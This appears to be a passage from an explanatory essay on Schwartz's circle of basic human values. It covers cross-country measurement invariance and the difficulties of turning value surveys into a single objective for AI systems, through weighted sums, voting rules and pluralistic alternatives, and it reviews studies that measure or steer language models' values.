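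Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, distinguish three levels of measurement invariance, each adding a requirement to the one before.

| Level | What has to be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which portraits measure which value | The general structure of the values |
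| Metric | Also the loadings | How values vary together, and how strongly they predict other things |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average importance |

A raised intercept adds the same amount to everyone's answer in a country. This changes the country's average but not the correlations within it, so comparing averages across countries requires scalar invariance.

Schwartz and Cieciuch tested these levels by forcing the loadings, and then the intercepts, to be equal across their 49 groups. They measured fit with the comparative fit index, on which 1 is a perfect fit, and accepted a drop of up to about 0.01 at each step. For conservation values, the index fell from 0.940 to 0.933 with equal loadings, and then to 0.865 with equal intercepts. Conservation, self-transcendence and openness to change all reached the metric level but not the scalar one.

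Self-enhancement did not fully reach even the metric level. Its model fitted less well in less developed countries, where people may distinguish less between success, wealth and control over others.

Schwartz and Cieciuch conclude that researchers can compare the correlates of most values across these groups, as well as each group's ranking of values, but not the groups' average scores. The evidence supports comparing rankings less strongly than comparing correlations, because unequal intercepts can also change a ranking. In a group with the median scores, raising the ratings of all three portraits for conformity to rules by half a point would move that value from sixteenth place to ninth. Bringing power over people level with caring would take a shift of more than two points. The top and bottom of the ranking are therefore much safer to compare than the middle.

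Unequal intercepts also make the small share of variation between countries harder to interpret. Some of that variation may come from the wording of questions, and unequal intercepts may hide real differences by offsetting them.

Averages can be easier to compare across fewer, more similar countries. In eight countries, six of them European, an earlier version of the questionnaire reached the scalar level for 10 of the 19 values. Cieciuch and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a looser test, which allows small differences in loadings and intercepts as long as they average zero, and all 19 values passed. Simulations suggest that such differences do little harm. But the samples were small and not representative, and these results do not make averages comparable across the 49 groups.

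### Who answered the questions

The samples also limit comparisons between countries. In the 49-group study, researchers in each country recruited their own respondents, and most samples were made up of people who were easy to reach. The average age ranged from 19 in Costa Rica to 46 in South Africa, and the proportion of women ranged from 42% in India to 81% in Portugal. Older people care much less about stimulation, so a difference in average stimulation scores between Costa Rica and South Africa might only reflect age.

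Schwartz and Bardi's national samples also have gaps. The Chinese sample was 208 factory workers in Shanghai, and the Japanese sample was 207 adults in Osaka. The only sample from sub-Saharan Africa was of employed White South Africans, whose ranking was closer to the average than any other (0.97). Ghana and South Africa are the only African countries among the 49 groups. The evidence for a common ranking is therefore most limited in sub-Saharan Africa, where the ranking seems to fail.

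### What people count as acting on a value

People who agree on an abstract value may still disagree about what it requires. In the comparison of 60 countries, Hanel and colleagues found the largest gaps in answers to concrete moral questions. The survey asked people to rate how justifiable they found things like abortion and homosexuality, on a scale from 1 to 10. Pakistanis averaged 1.6 and the Dutch 6.7, and answers from the two countries furthest apart overlapped by only 6%.

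Turks value equality as much as people in other European countries do, but they support gender equality less, according to research that Hanel and colleagues cite in their article on examples of values. In most of the other countries, people who valued equality more also tended to support gender equality more, but in Turkey the relationship was slightly negative.

For that article, the researchers asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and Britain to describe situations in which certain values mattered. Each person considered four of 23 values. People from the same country often gave different examples. Across all 23 values, only seven examples were given by at least half of the Brazilians who considered the relevant value, and only seven by at least half of the British. No example was that common in India, although the Indian participants wrote in English and the researchers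 found some of their answers hard to interpret. When asked about protecting the environment, 62% of Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3% of Indians.

In a second study, 427 Brazilian and 250 British students read short examples and chose which of six values each served best. Both groups clearly chose the intended value for 86 of 137 examples. So people in the two countries mostly recognized the same acts as expressing a value, even when different acts came to mind first.

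Only five examples produced differences of at least 50 percentage points, but in one of them Brazilians and Britons linked the same behaviour to opposed values. For "living your own life and not following the crowd", 84% of Brazilians chose self-discipline and 83% of the British chose freedom. Schwartz's survey counts self-discipline as conformity and freedom as self-direction, which are on opposite sides of the value circle.

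Individuals can also apply a value unevenly. In *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally* (2009), Maio, Hahn and colleagues first asked 20 Cardiff students about discrimination at work. Nearly all found discrimination against either women or left-handed people highly unacceptable, but they considered discrimination against women a more typical case.

In four experiments, participants thought about a typical case of inequality, an atypical case, or just equality as a value. They then divided points between their own team and a rival one, usually in what they believed was a separate study. Those who had considered a typical case treated the teams more equally than the other two groups did. Changes in how participants saw the abstract value did not explain the effect. Maio and colleagues suggest that thinking about a typical case makes people more likely to see the next situation as a question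 of equality.

These experiments resemble the priming studies, so some of the same caution applies. If the effect is real, even a perfectly accurate rating of how much someone values equality would not be enough to predict when they will treat others equally.

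## Combining survey scores into one objective

Someone who wants an AI system to act on human values might start from the survey results. Developers train or instruct such a system to pursue an objective, which may be a quantity or a rule. The simplest way to build one from a survey is a weighted sum: score each possible action on every basic value, multiply each score by the average priority that respondents gave that value, and add up the results. For an action with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ on *n* values, and weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the objective is

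*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

and the system picks the action with the highest total. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a formula that combines several objectives into one number a "commensurating function", and weighted sums are among their examples. The idea is attractive because anyone can read the weights and argue about them. But each step needs information that value surveys do not supply.

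### What a weight has to mean

The first difficulty is that an action's score for self-direction depends on who does the scoring. In the study by Hanel and colleagues, for example, Brazilian and British students linked not following the crowd to opposed values. Language models disagree too. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) had several models rate 10,000 texts for each of Schwartz's values, on a scale from −10 (strongly against the value) to 10. The models contradicted each other about whether a text was for or against the value 48% of the time. Scores built from rankings of the texts cut this to 29%. But Kim and colleagues estimate those scores separately for each value, so a 5 for security does not necessarily mean the same strength of support as a 5 for stimulation.

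In a weighted sum of values, the weights determine how much of one value makes up for a loss of another. If security has twice the weight of self-direction, one point of security makes up for two points of self-direction. Survey respondents say how much a value matters to them without knowing how much of it is at stake, so they never state such a trade-off.

A head teacher who rates security above self-direction may let pupils explore alone on a school trip if the worst that can happen is a scraped knee, but she won't if they could drown. Her value priorities are the same in both cases, but she would give up much more of the pupils' independence to remove the risk of drowning. To learn how much security she would trade for self-direction, a researcher would have to ask about specific amounts, such as how much extra risk she would accept for an unsupervised afternoon.

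Ratings also have no natural zero, so the ratio between two scores depends on how the answers are numbered. Anna, the invented respondent from earlier, scored 5.5 for self-direction and 3.0 for power, which would make self-direction about 1.8 times as important. If the survey's designers had numbered the six options from 0 to 5 instead of 1 to 6, the same answers would have given 4.5 and 2.0, a ratio of 2.25. Centred scores are even less suitable as weights, because many are negative. Power over people has a median of −1.40 in Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 groups. Using that score as a weight would make the system treat any gain in authority as a harm, when the respondents only said that other things mattered more.

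A correlation doesn't give an exchange rate between values either. Openness to change and conservation correlate at −0.73 after centring, but this does not mean that people would give up 0.73 units of one for a unit of the other. In the invented village with a correlation of −1, the villagers would probably all make similar trade-offs.

Neighbouring values cause a different problem. They share a motive, so an action that serves one often serves the other, and the sum may count the same benefit twice. If all values have equal weight, universalism has a tenth of the total in Schwartz's list of ten values, but 3/19, or about 16%, in his list of 19, which splits it into three. Stimulation, which he did not split, falls from 10% to about 5%. The objective now gives more weight to equality and protecting nature, and less to excitement, only because psychologists divided some values more finely.

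Voting theorists call a related problem "clones". *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes a group in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed as separate options, its supporters split evenly between them and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. Duplication hurts an option in that vote, but it helps a value in a weighted sum.

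A partial remedy would be to weight each value in proportion to its share of the circle. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of research on combining human judgements, describe an analogous method by Procaccia and others for handling near-identical answers from a language model. It gives an answer less weight when more of the other answers are similar to it. But Schwartz's theory does not fix the distances between values, so it does not determine how large each value's share of the circle should be.

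Finally, researchers have to decide how much each respondent counts. If they add up raw ratings, Anna contributes 45 points and Ben 35, so she supplies 56% of the total weight. Centring the ratings gives them equal weight but ignores how much each of them cares overall. Giving people an equal say is a familiar democratic principle and a good reason to centre the ratings, but the reason is political rather than empirical. In comparisons between countries, translation can also shift average ratings.

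### Two groups and three dress codes

Even with perfect scores and weights, averaging can lead to an odd choice. Suppose a school asks an AI system to recommend a dress code. Half the parents give self-direction a weight of 0.7 and conformity 0.3, and the other half do the reverse. The system compares a lenient code, a strict one and a compromise.

| Dress code | Score for self-direction | Score for conformity | Total for self-direction parents | Total for conformity parents | Total with average weights |
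|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Strict | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Compromise | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The free code's total for the self-direction parents, for example, is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. With the average weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the compromise ranks last, although it is the second choice of both groups. The compromise also has the best worst-case result, because it leaves nobody below 0.45, while either extreme leaves half of the parents with 0.34.

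The two extremes tie, so a tiny change in the sample decides between them. With 501 parents who favor self-direction and 499 others, the system recommends the free code. Another sample of 1,000 parents from the same population could easily reverse that recommendation.

A system that maximizes a weighted sum of these two scores would never recommend the compromise, whatever the survey found. If self-direction has weight *w* and conformity 1 − *w*, the free code scores 0.1 + 0.8*w* and the strict code 0.9 − 0.8*w*. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more, while the compromise always scores 0.45.

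A defender of weighted sums can answer that this is a bad compromise, because its two scores add up to 0.90, while those of each extreme add up to 1.00. If it scored 0.55 on both values, it would have the highest weighted sum under the average weights. The school could also toss a coin or alternate between free and strict years. Both groups would then average 0.50, which is more than the compromise gives them.

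This is a strong reply, but it holds only if a year at 0.66 makes up for a year at 0.34, and it does not help when a decision is hard to reverse. A coin toss is fair beforehand, but half of the parents end up with 0.34. The example therefore shows that the total doesn't reflect how scores are distributed, but it doesn't prove that adding is irrational. A score of 0.50 may mean 0.50 for everybody, or 0.66 for some and 0.34 for others.

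Asking people to compare options instead of rating values does not avoid the problem. Developers of language models commonly collect such comparisons between answers and use them to fit one score per answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that, under ideal conditions, this score ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that favours the option a random person is most likely to prefer to a random alternative. In the school example, that chance is exactly one half for each dress code, so the comparisons would not distinguish the compromise from the extremes.

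If each person makes only one comparison, the results also cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two options from one that is evenly and bitterly divided. Witte and colleagues objected to averaging value priorities within a country for the same reason. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the different kinds of voter, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences.

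### Voting on a line and on a circle

Voting doesn't require exchange rates between values, because people only rank the options. Suppose 2% of the parents like the compromise best and the rest are still evenly split between the two extremes. The compromise then beats each extreme by 51% to 49%, even though no set of weights would give it the highest weighted sum.

It wins because the dress codes lie on a line from free to strict, and each parent likes a code less the further it is from their favourite. The middle parent's favourite therefore beats every other option. Against a stricter code, it gets the votes of the middle parent and everyone whose favourite is freer, who together form a majority. The same reasoning applies against a freer code.

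When values are arranged in a circle, there is no median voter. In this invented example, three people each rank the four higher-order values by the priority an AI system should give them when they conflict.

| Person | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | Openness to change | Self-enhancement | Self-transcendence | Conservation |
| David | Self-enhancement | Conservation | Openness to change | Self-transcendence |
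| Emma | Self-transcendence | Conservation | Openness to change | Self-enhancement |

All three rank the opposite of their first choice last, as the value circle predicts. But Clara and Emma prefer openness to self-enhancement, Clara and David prefer self-enhancement to conservation, and David and Emma prefer conservation to openness, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Self-transcendence doesn't resolve this, because Clara and David prefer openness to it. Whichever value the system puts first, two of the three people prefer another.

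Peters and Lackner (2020), in *Preferences Single-Peaked on a Circle*, studied rankings of this kind, in which options become less attractive in both directions around the circle from a person's favourite. They proved that such rankings can produce any pattern of majorities. The proof uses pairs of voters whose rankings both follow the circle and cancel out on every pair of options except one. Combining enough of these pairs of voters can produce any set of wins and losses.

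The circle also does not prevent tactical voting. With three or more options on a circle, any rule that always picks one winner, and under which any option can win, will sometimes reward a voter for giving a false ranking, unless one fixed person always decides. This differs from a line, where choosing the middle voter's favourite gives nobody a reason to misstate their own. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) adds that even when the majorities on a circle form a consistent ranking, that ranking need not follow the circle.

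Peters and Lackner were considering other circles, such as possible times of day for a regular meeting or possible airport sites around a city. Applying their result to survey values is an inference that assumes each person's ranking follows the value circle. The unfolding studies found this to be roughly true for most people.

The result also doesn't show how often cycles occur. Clara, David and Emma are spread around the whole circle. No cycle can occur if an odd number of people all lean towards the same half of the circle and each finds a value less appealing the further it is from their own position. For any two values, a line through the centre then separates the people who prefer one from those who prefer the other. The middle person is always on the larger side, so the majority's ranking matches that person's. In most countries, the average person puts benevolence near the top and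 power at the bottom, so cycles over broad values may be uncommon.

When a cycle does occur, the choice of voting rule decides the result. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, A, B and C. If each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second, C wins. If the option with the fewest first places drops out and its votes pass to the others, A wins. If the rule ignores the narrowest majority, B wins.

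No rule for combining rankings removes this difficulty entirely. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a method that turns every possible set of rankings into a consistent group ranking cannot both respect unanimous preferences and decide between two options purely by how people rank those two, unless one person always gets their way. Conitzer and colleagues explain that designers of voting rules usually give up the second requirement and let other options influence the choice between two.

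### Does stable conflict rule out a single objective?

These difficulties may seem to support a much bolder claim, that values conflict stably and so no single objective can be right. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Surveys show that people's values conflict in a stable pattern.
2. If values conflict, no single quantity can represent them.
3. An objective is right only if it represents what people value.
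4. Therefore no single objective can be right.

Surveys show a stable pattern in which people who give one higher-order value more priority tend to give the opposing one less, although some narrower oppositions are probably weaker in poorer countries. But this pattern across people does not establish that any particular action forces a choice between those values.

A weighted sum could represent conflict between values even if that conflict were constant. Weights are needed because values conflict, and if one dress code scored highest on both self-direction and conformity, the school would not need them. A shopper who pays a little more for better shoes easily settles a conflict between price and quality.

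The argument requires values to be incommensurable, not just in conflict. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that ultimate ends such as liberty and equality can conflict, and that no common measure resolves every conflict. Ruth Chang, another philosopher, distinguishes between options that lack a common unit and options that cannot be compared. Saving a stranger's life and telling a good joke share no unit, but nearly everyone can say which matters more. Comparison is hard when people cannot say either that one option is better or that the two are equally good.

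Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, draw on Chang's work and call such cases "preferential gaps". Their example is a person who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Suppose she prefers neither, even when the move comes with a slightly better flat. Then she does not value the two options equally, because if she did, that small improvement would make her prefer to move.

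A range of weights can reproduce this, but a single number cannot, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher. For example, a mother might be able to say only that self-direction deserves between 40% and 60% of the weight in the school's dress code. As that weight rises from 40% to 60%, the free code's score rises from 0.42 to 0.58 and the strict code's falls from 0.58 to 0.42, so neither is better at every weight. A slightly improved free code, which scores 0.92 on self-direction and 0.12 on the other value, beats the old one at every weight but the strict one only at some. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend methods that leave such comparisons unresolved, for instance by keeping a separate score for each value.

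Value surveys cannot show whether people have such gaps, because respondents have to tick an answer. Someone who rates freedom and security equally high may know how she would trade one against the other, or may have no idea. The evidence has to come from studies designed to detect incomplete preferences, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite two that found them.

A system can choose an option without having judged it better, and a system that advises a person can leave a hard choice to her. Both points count against the possible defence of a single score that a system has to do something, and that whatever it does implies some ranking of the options. Incommensurability still does not rule out a single score everywhere. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept one for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a journey or solving maths homework, where people are usually willing to weigh one thing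 against another.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that an objective is right only if it represents what people value. Schwartz argues that people give less importance to values they cannot act on. If a country's police punished independence for long enough, everyone there might come to rank conformity first. Their priorities would not conflict, and a weighted sum would represent them perfectly, but maximizing it would favor more of the restrictions that produced their answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar point, citing Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum on how people adapt their preferences to what is available.

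AI systems could cause such adaptation. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences while interacting with a system. If the objective is only to satisfy the preferences they express, it makes no difference whether a system respects them or gains their agreement by changing what they want.

Deciding what ought to be done based on what people value requires a moral or political principle. One possible principle is that public institutions should respond to the priorities of the people who live under them. Anyone who accepts this has good reason to consult surveys. But the surveys don't establish the principle, and its supporters can still disagree about whether to follow the average, the majority or the people who would lose most. Disagreement also doesn't prove that there is no right answer, since people disagreed about slavery for centuries even though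 it was wrong.

The argument therefore fails. A single objective can even include instructions for handling conflict, such as recommending the option with the best worst-case result or asking the people concerned. It follows only that value surveys alone cannot justify any particular set of weights.

### Protecting whoever loses most

Worst-case rules look at each group's own total and choose the option whose lowest total is highest. In the school, that is the compromise. There are also rules between this one and the plain average. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of them, which combine the totals *u* of different people or groups as

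[average of *u*^(1 − α)]^(1/(1 − α))

The number α sets how strongly the rule penalizes inequality. At α = 0, the formula gives the ordinary average. At α = 1, the formula is undefined, and the geometric mean replaces it. As α grows without limit, only the lowest total affects the result. The formula gives these results for the dress codes.

| α | Free or strict code | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
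| 1 | 0.474 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.449 | 0.450 |
| No limit | 0.340 | 0.450 |

The compromise wins only when α is at least about 1.95, so a moderate dislike of inequality would still lead to one of the extremes. A questionnaire about basic values does not measure α, so somebody has to choose it.

A strict worst-case rule can also give a tiny minority control. Suppose the school can choose only the free or the strict code, 99% of the parents are self-direction parents, and the other 1% care only about conformity. The free code gives each conformity parent a total of 0.10, while the strict code gives each self-direction parent 0.34, so the rule imposes the strict code on the other 99%.

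These rules also assume that one group's 0.34 means the same as another's. Sorensen and colleagues warn that reported values may not be on a common scale. If people know that the lowest total decides, they have a reason to report a low one. People can also gain by exaggerating when scores are averaged. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, an evaluator who thinks an answer deserves 3 expects two others to give it 6 each. Reporting 0 instead of 3 lowers the average from 5 to 4 but leaves the median at 6.

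### A separate profile for each person

If an AI system used separate weights for each user, parents who favor self-direction and parents who favor conformity could each get advice that suits them. Each group's total would be 0.66. Sorensen and colleagues call a model "steerable" if it can faithfully reflect a chosen value or perspective in this way.

Profiles work when one person's answer doesn't bind anyone else, as with advice on what to wear at the weekend, but they don't settle a rule that everyone has to share. Conitzer and colleagues make the same distinction when they consider giving different groups different AI systems. People who disagree about dinner can go to separate restaurants, but a national government may need one system for all its citizens. Several systems with competing goals might also conflict with each other.

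A profile still needs exchange rates between values, and a two-item score good enough for comparing large groups may be too unreliable to describe one person. Keeping a system to a profile is also difficult. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, steered language models towards one of two opposed Schwartz values in ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. When the user pushed towards the other value, whichever value matched the model's original leaning often prevailed, and effects that looked successful early often faded or reversed.

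### Giving several answers

A system can set out every reasonable answer instead of choosing one for people. Sorensen and colleagues call this "Overton pluralism", after the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable. The school would receive all three dress codes with the case for each. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train even a single small model to answer this way, without a separate model to merge the different views.

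Presenting all the reasonable answers avoids the need for weights, but someone must decide which answers are reasonable, and that gives them great influence. If they decide badly, the system may present a fringe opinion as equal to a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, although they note that this is hard for language models. The approach also doesn't work when the system must choose a single action. A school, for example, cannot adopt three dress codes at once.

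A related idea is to give each answer as often as people in the population would. Half of the parents who asked would then hear the case for the free code, and the other half would hear the case for the strict one. This is useful for simulating a survey, but less useful to a parent who wants advice and gets one view at random. It also repeats harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

### Deliberation and agreed standards

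Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, reject averaging because different values suit different situations and people's values improve as they learn. An average would discard both local knowledge and recent learning. They propose a procedure in which people judge which values are wiser in a given situation.

They tried it with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three questions, such as how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A chatbot then interviewed them about what they pay attention to in such situations and summarized the answer on a card. One card described encouraging the girl to make her own choice, and another described helping her find people with more life experience. Reduced to single words, these values might be "autonomy"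 and "authority", which sound opposed, but one reply can follow the instructions on both cards.

Next, participants read short stories in which somebody moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. Where most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. The researchers left about 4% of conflicts unresolved. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the result was fair even if others had not judged their value the wisest.

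These figures are encouraging, but they measure satisfaction with the procedure, not the quality of its results. The language model GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants read only the case for one side. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could influence the outcome. Some of the agreement also comes from how they define a value. They exclude slogans such as "Abortion is murder" and look for a personal concern behind them, but people who agree about that concern may still want opposite laws.

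Conitzer and colleagues would keep voting but make it explicit. A jury representing the people affected would rank a system's possible answers, and a voting rule chosen in advance would combine the rankings before any training. In another version, jurors would also rate how well each answer satisfies a fixed list of principles. The system would learn to judge answers by each principle separately and then to combine those judgements. This version comes closest to repairing the weighted sum, because the trade-offs between principles would come from people's decisions about concrete cases instead of from ratings of abstract values.

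Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that one set of priorities should govern every system. They propose that the people affected by a system negotiate and agree on standards that fit its role. An assistant that helps someone decide whether to emigrate should inform her and respect her choice, even if most people would choose differently. A system that drafts school rules might instead have to report how each option affects each group of parents. People with different value priorities may find it easier to agree on such a standard than on whether self-direction matters more than conformity. If they can't agree on a standard either, they will need some rule for deciding, and every such rule has the weaknesses of voting or averaging.

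## Language models measured and trained with the value circle

Researchers find the value circle in surveys by comparing people. A language model is a single system, so looking for the circle in one requires another source of variation. Researchers have compared patterns of activity inside a model, repeated answers from the same model, and answers to many situations. They have also used the circle to choose what a model should aim for. The circle appears in some of this work, but several studies assume things about human values that the surveys don't support.

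### Looking for the circle inside a model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, looked for a direction in these numbers for each of Schwartz's ten values. They collected 26,334 opening questions relevant to values from real conversations with chatbots. Models answered them once with no instruction about values and once with an instruction to prioritize a particular value. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted the answers into those that expressed the value and those that did not. The value's direction was the difference between the two groups' average activations.

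Each value therefore had two directions, one for spontaneous and one for instructed expression. Han and colleagues extracted what the two had in common and mapped the ten shared directions. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, a two-dimensional map captured 72.5% of the variation between them. Ten points can spread over at most nine dimensions, so two dimensions would have captured about 22% if the variation had been spread evenly.

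The researchers also fitted the map to Schwartz's circle, because a flat arrangement need not be circular or in the right order. The four higher-order values matched fairly well (an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match), and the ten separate values matched better than random arrangements did. The parts that the spontaneous and instructed directions did not share showed no circle, so the method does not produce a circle from every set of ten directions.

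The labelling may explain some of the closeness between neighbouring values. If GPT-4o-mini labels many of the same answers as expressing both benevolence and universalism, the two values will have similar directions for that reason alone. The meanings of the words could also be enough to produce the circle. Coelho and colleagues' participants roughly reproduced it just by comparing the values' meanings, so a model that represents those meanings well should show a similar pattern, whether or not it has priorities of its own.

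A card-sorting study found much less resemblance between models and people. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, had 35 people and 12 models arrange 140 moral statements by priority in nine columns, with a fixed number in each column. Each model did this ten times at each of two randomness settings. The human sorts yielded three viewpoints, labelled "Empathic Protection", "Civic Decency" and "Liberty & Accountability". The researchers then compared the distances between statements in the human structure with those in each model's. The correlation was never above 0.18, and it was slightly negative for some models.

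This is weak evidence against the value circle, because the models were compared with those three human viewpoints, not with Schwartz's circle. The human viewpoints also reflect differences between people, while each model's structure reflects differences between its own ten attempts. If one woman sorted the cards ten times, the differences would mostly show which cards she was unsure how to place, which may have little to do with how people differ from each other. Two Qwen models gave the same sort every time, so they had no structure to compare.

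A simpler comparison avoids this problem, but the models did poorly on it too. Zheng and colleagues correlated each model's average sort with the human viewpoint it most resembled, and the median correlation was only 0.14. The task format may partly explain the low score, because people moved cards around on a screen while the models had to write out 140 identifiers in order of priority.

### Twelve conflicts between opposed values

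In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) took 12 pairs of opposed values from the circle and wrote three scenarios for each. In one, a country plans a huge water project that would make it dominant in its region but devastate ecosystems downstream, which sets power against universalism. GPT-4o turned the scenarios into 1,440 questions. Ten models answered them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and GPT-4o then scored how strongly the answers expressed each value. The ten models also filled in the 40-item PVQ.

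The models' priorities in the conflicts differed from those in the questionnaire. Benevolence and tradition became relatively more important in all ten models, while conformity became less important in nine and universalism in eight. When the researchers demanded an immediate, binding choice, the importance of security rose in all ten models and that of conformity in eight, while that of tradition fell in nine.

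Tradition and conformity share a wedge of the circle, but they moved in opposite directions both times. Both were set against the same three values (self-direction, stimulation and hedonism), so the choice of opposing values cannot explain the difference. A possible reason is that the questionnaire measures tradition partly by modesty, while a scenario about tradition is more likely to concern customs.

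Zhang and colleagues describe each of their 12 pairs as "a genuine motivational trade-off" and consider the theory universally applicable because researchers have tested it in so many countries. The surveys support universality only for the broad oppositions between higher-order values, which appeared in every sample that Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz analysed. The 12 pairs are narrower. Self-direction and conformity, for example, are probably only about half as strongly opposed where people differ little on growth against self-protection. Self-direction and security are also one of the pairs, yet in a typical group among Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49, the average person rates both above their own average rating.

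Even the broad oppositions have many exceptions. If an AI system assumed that every user who gives openness above-average priority gives conservation below-average priority, it would be wrong about roughly one in four of those users.

The researchers also had to write a conflict into every scenario, though they could have written scenarios in which a single act served both values. The circle is a reasonable guide to where trade-offs are common, but the survey findings don't justify building it into a model as a fixed rule.

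### Training towards one value

If values are connected, training a model to strengthen one value might unintentionally change others. Chen and Shen (2026), in *VALUE ALIGNMENT TAX*, tried to measure such side effects. They generated 264 everyday scenes set in 12 countries. For each scene and each of 56 items based on Schwartz's older survey, they generated one action that expresses the item and one that suppresses it, making 29,568 actions. Four models rated actions from this set on a five-point scale before and after the researchers tried to strengthen security or weaken power, hedonism or stimulation.

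Most of these attempts used examples in the prompt. The researchers also trained one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate chosen answers, and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches it to prefer one answer in a pair over the other. The table shows the change in the target value, averaged over the versions saved during training. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means a change in the intended direction.

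| Aim | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen security | −0.12 | −0.15 |
| Weaken power | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Weaken stimulation | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Weaken hedonism | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Training meant to strengthen the value of security weakened it with both methods. A developer would have to check that training changed the target value at all before asking whether other values changed as the circle predicts.

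To study the other values, Chen and Shen calculated how much each value's score shifted from one case to the next and correlated these shifts. If the circle holds, shifts in security should correlate positively with shifts in conformity, which is next to it, and negatively with shifts in stimulation, which is on the other side. Chen and Shen found that the values most strongly correlated with others were often conformity, tradition and security, which are next to each other, and concluded that their measure reproduces the circle.

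Their measure cannot show this because it squares the correlations before adding them, so a neighbouring value that rises with the target counts the same as an opposing value that falls as the target rises. Chen and Shen also base the claim on a plot, without a statistic for how well the circle fits. They define a more suitable quantity, the average change in each value per unit of change in the target, but don't use it to test the circle.

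The connections were weak as well. Chen and Shen summarize them by adding up the squared correlations between different values, dividing by the number of values and taking the square root. Ten values give 90 such correlations, since each pair counts twice. If the typical correlation is *r*, the summary is

√(90*r*² / 10) = 3*r*

With examples in the prompt, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.15, so the typical correlation between the shifts in two values was only about 0.03 to 0.05.

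One of Chen and Shen's examples does not fit the value circle. At a free health fair, a model helped guide families to the services they needed. After an attempt to suppress power, it waited quietly and let them manage on their own. Power lies across the circle from the self-transcendence values, so weakening it should, if anything, make a model more helpful. Perhaps guiding people is too similar to controlling them. Chen and Shen chose their examples because the change was large, so this case shows only that such a side effect can happen.

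Kim and colleagues tested pairs of values more directly, though they used instructions instead of training. They told models to answer as someone who values or rejects two things at once, either strongly or slightly. The effects roughly added up for similar values, but when the values were opposed, the models tended to favour one over the other. When models were told to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, one fell sharply while the other fell less or even rose slightly.

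When the models were given five instructions at once, the value they were told to hold most strongly dominated their answers. If that value was universalism, an instruction to strongly reject benevolence only brought benevolence close to neutral. Conformity could fall even though the models had been told to value it slightly.

These results fit the circle better, because neighbouring values supported each other and opposite values competed. But Kim and colleagues tested only five pairs from Schwartz's theory, and a model may be acting out a character whose values usually go together in books and conversations. It is still unclear whether training a model towards one value moves the others in the order of the circle. Researchers could test this by training each copy of a model towards a different value and checking whether the average shift in the other values depends on their distance from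 the target, as it did when Maio and colleagues changed students' rankings.

### From survey answers to a target for a model

*Value FULCRA* (2023), by Yao and colleagues, was an early proposal for stating a model's objective in Schwartz's terms. It mapped models' outputs onto his basic values, which lets a developer describe the behaviour they want as a position on each value. Schwartz's theory does not specify which position to choose, and later projects have tried to derive it from survey data.

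Kim and colleagues built value profiles for 22 groups of Americans, such as supporters of a political party or members of a religion, using opinion-poll questions and answers from the OpinionQA dataset. A language model scored how strongly each answer expressed each value, and the researchers combined the scores into a profile for each group. They then gave a model the profile and had it predict the group's most common answers.

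On average, this worked slightly better than just naming the group. Accuracy rose from 56.6% to 59.1% for Qwen3-32B and from 51.2% to 55.7% for Phi-4. Phi-4's accuracy rose from 44.5% to 57.4% for religious groups but fell from 60.3% to 57.2% for regions.

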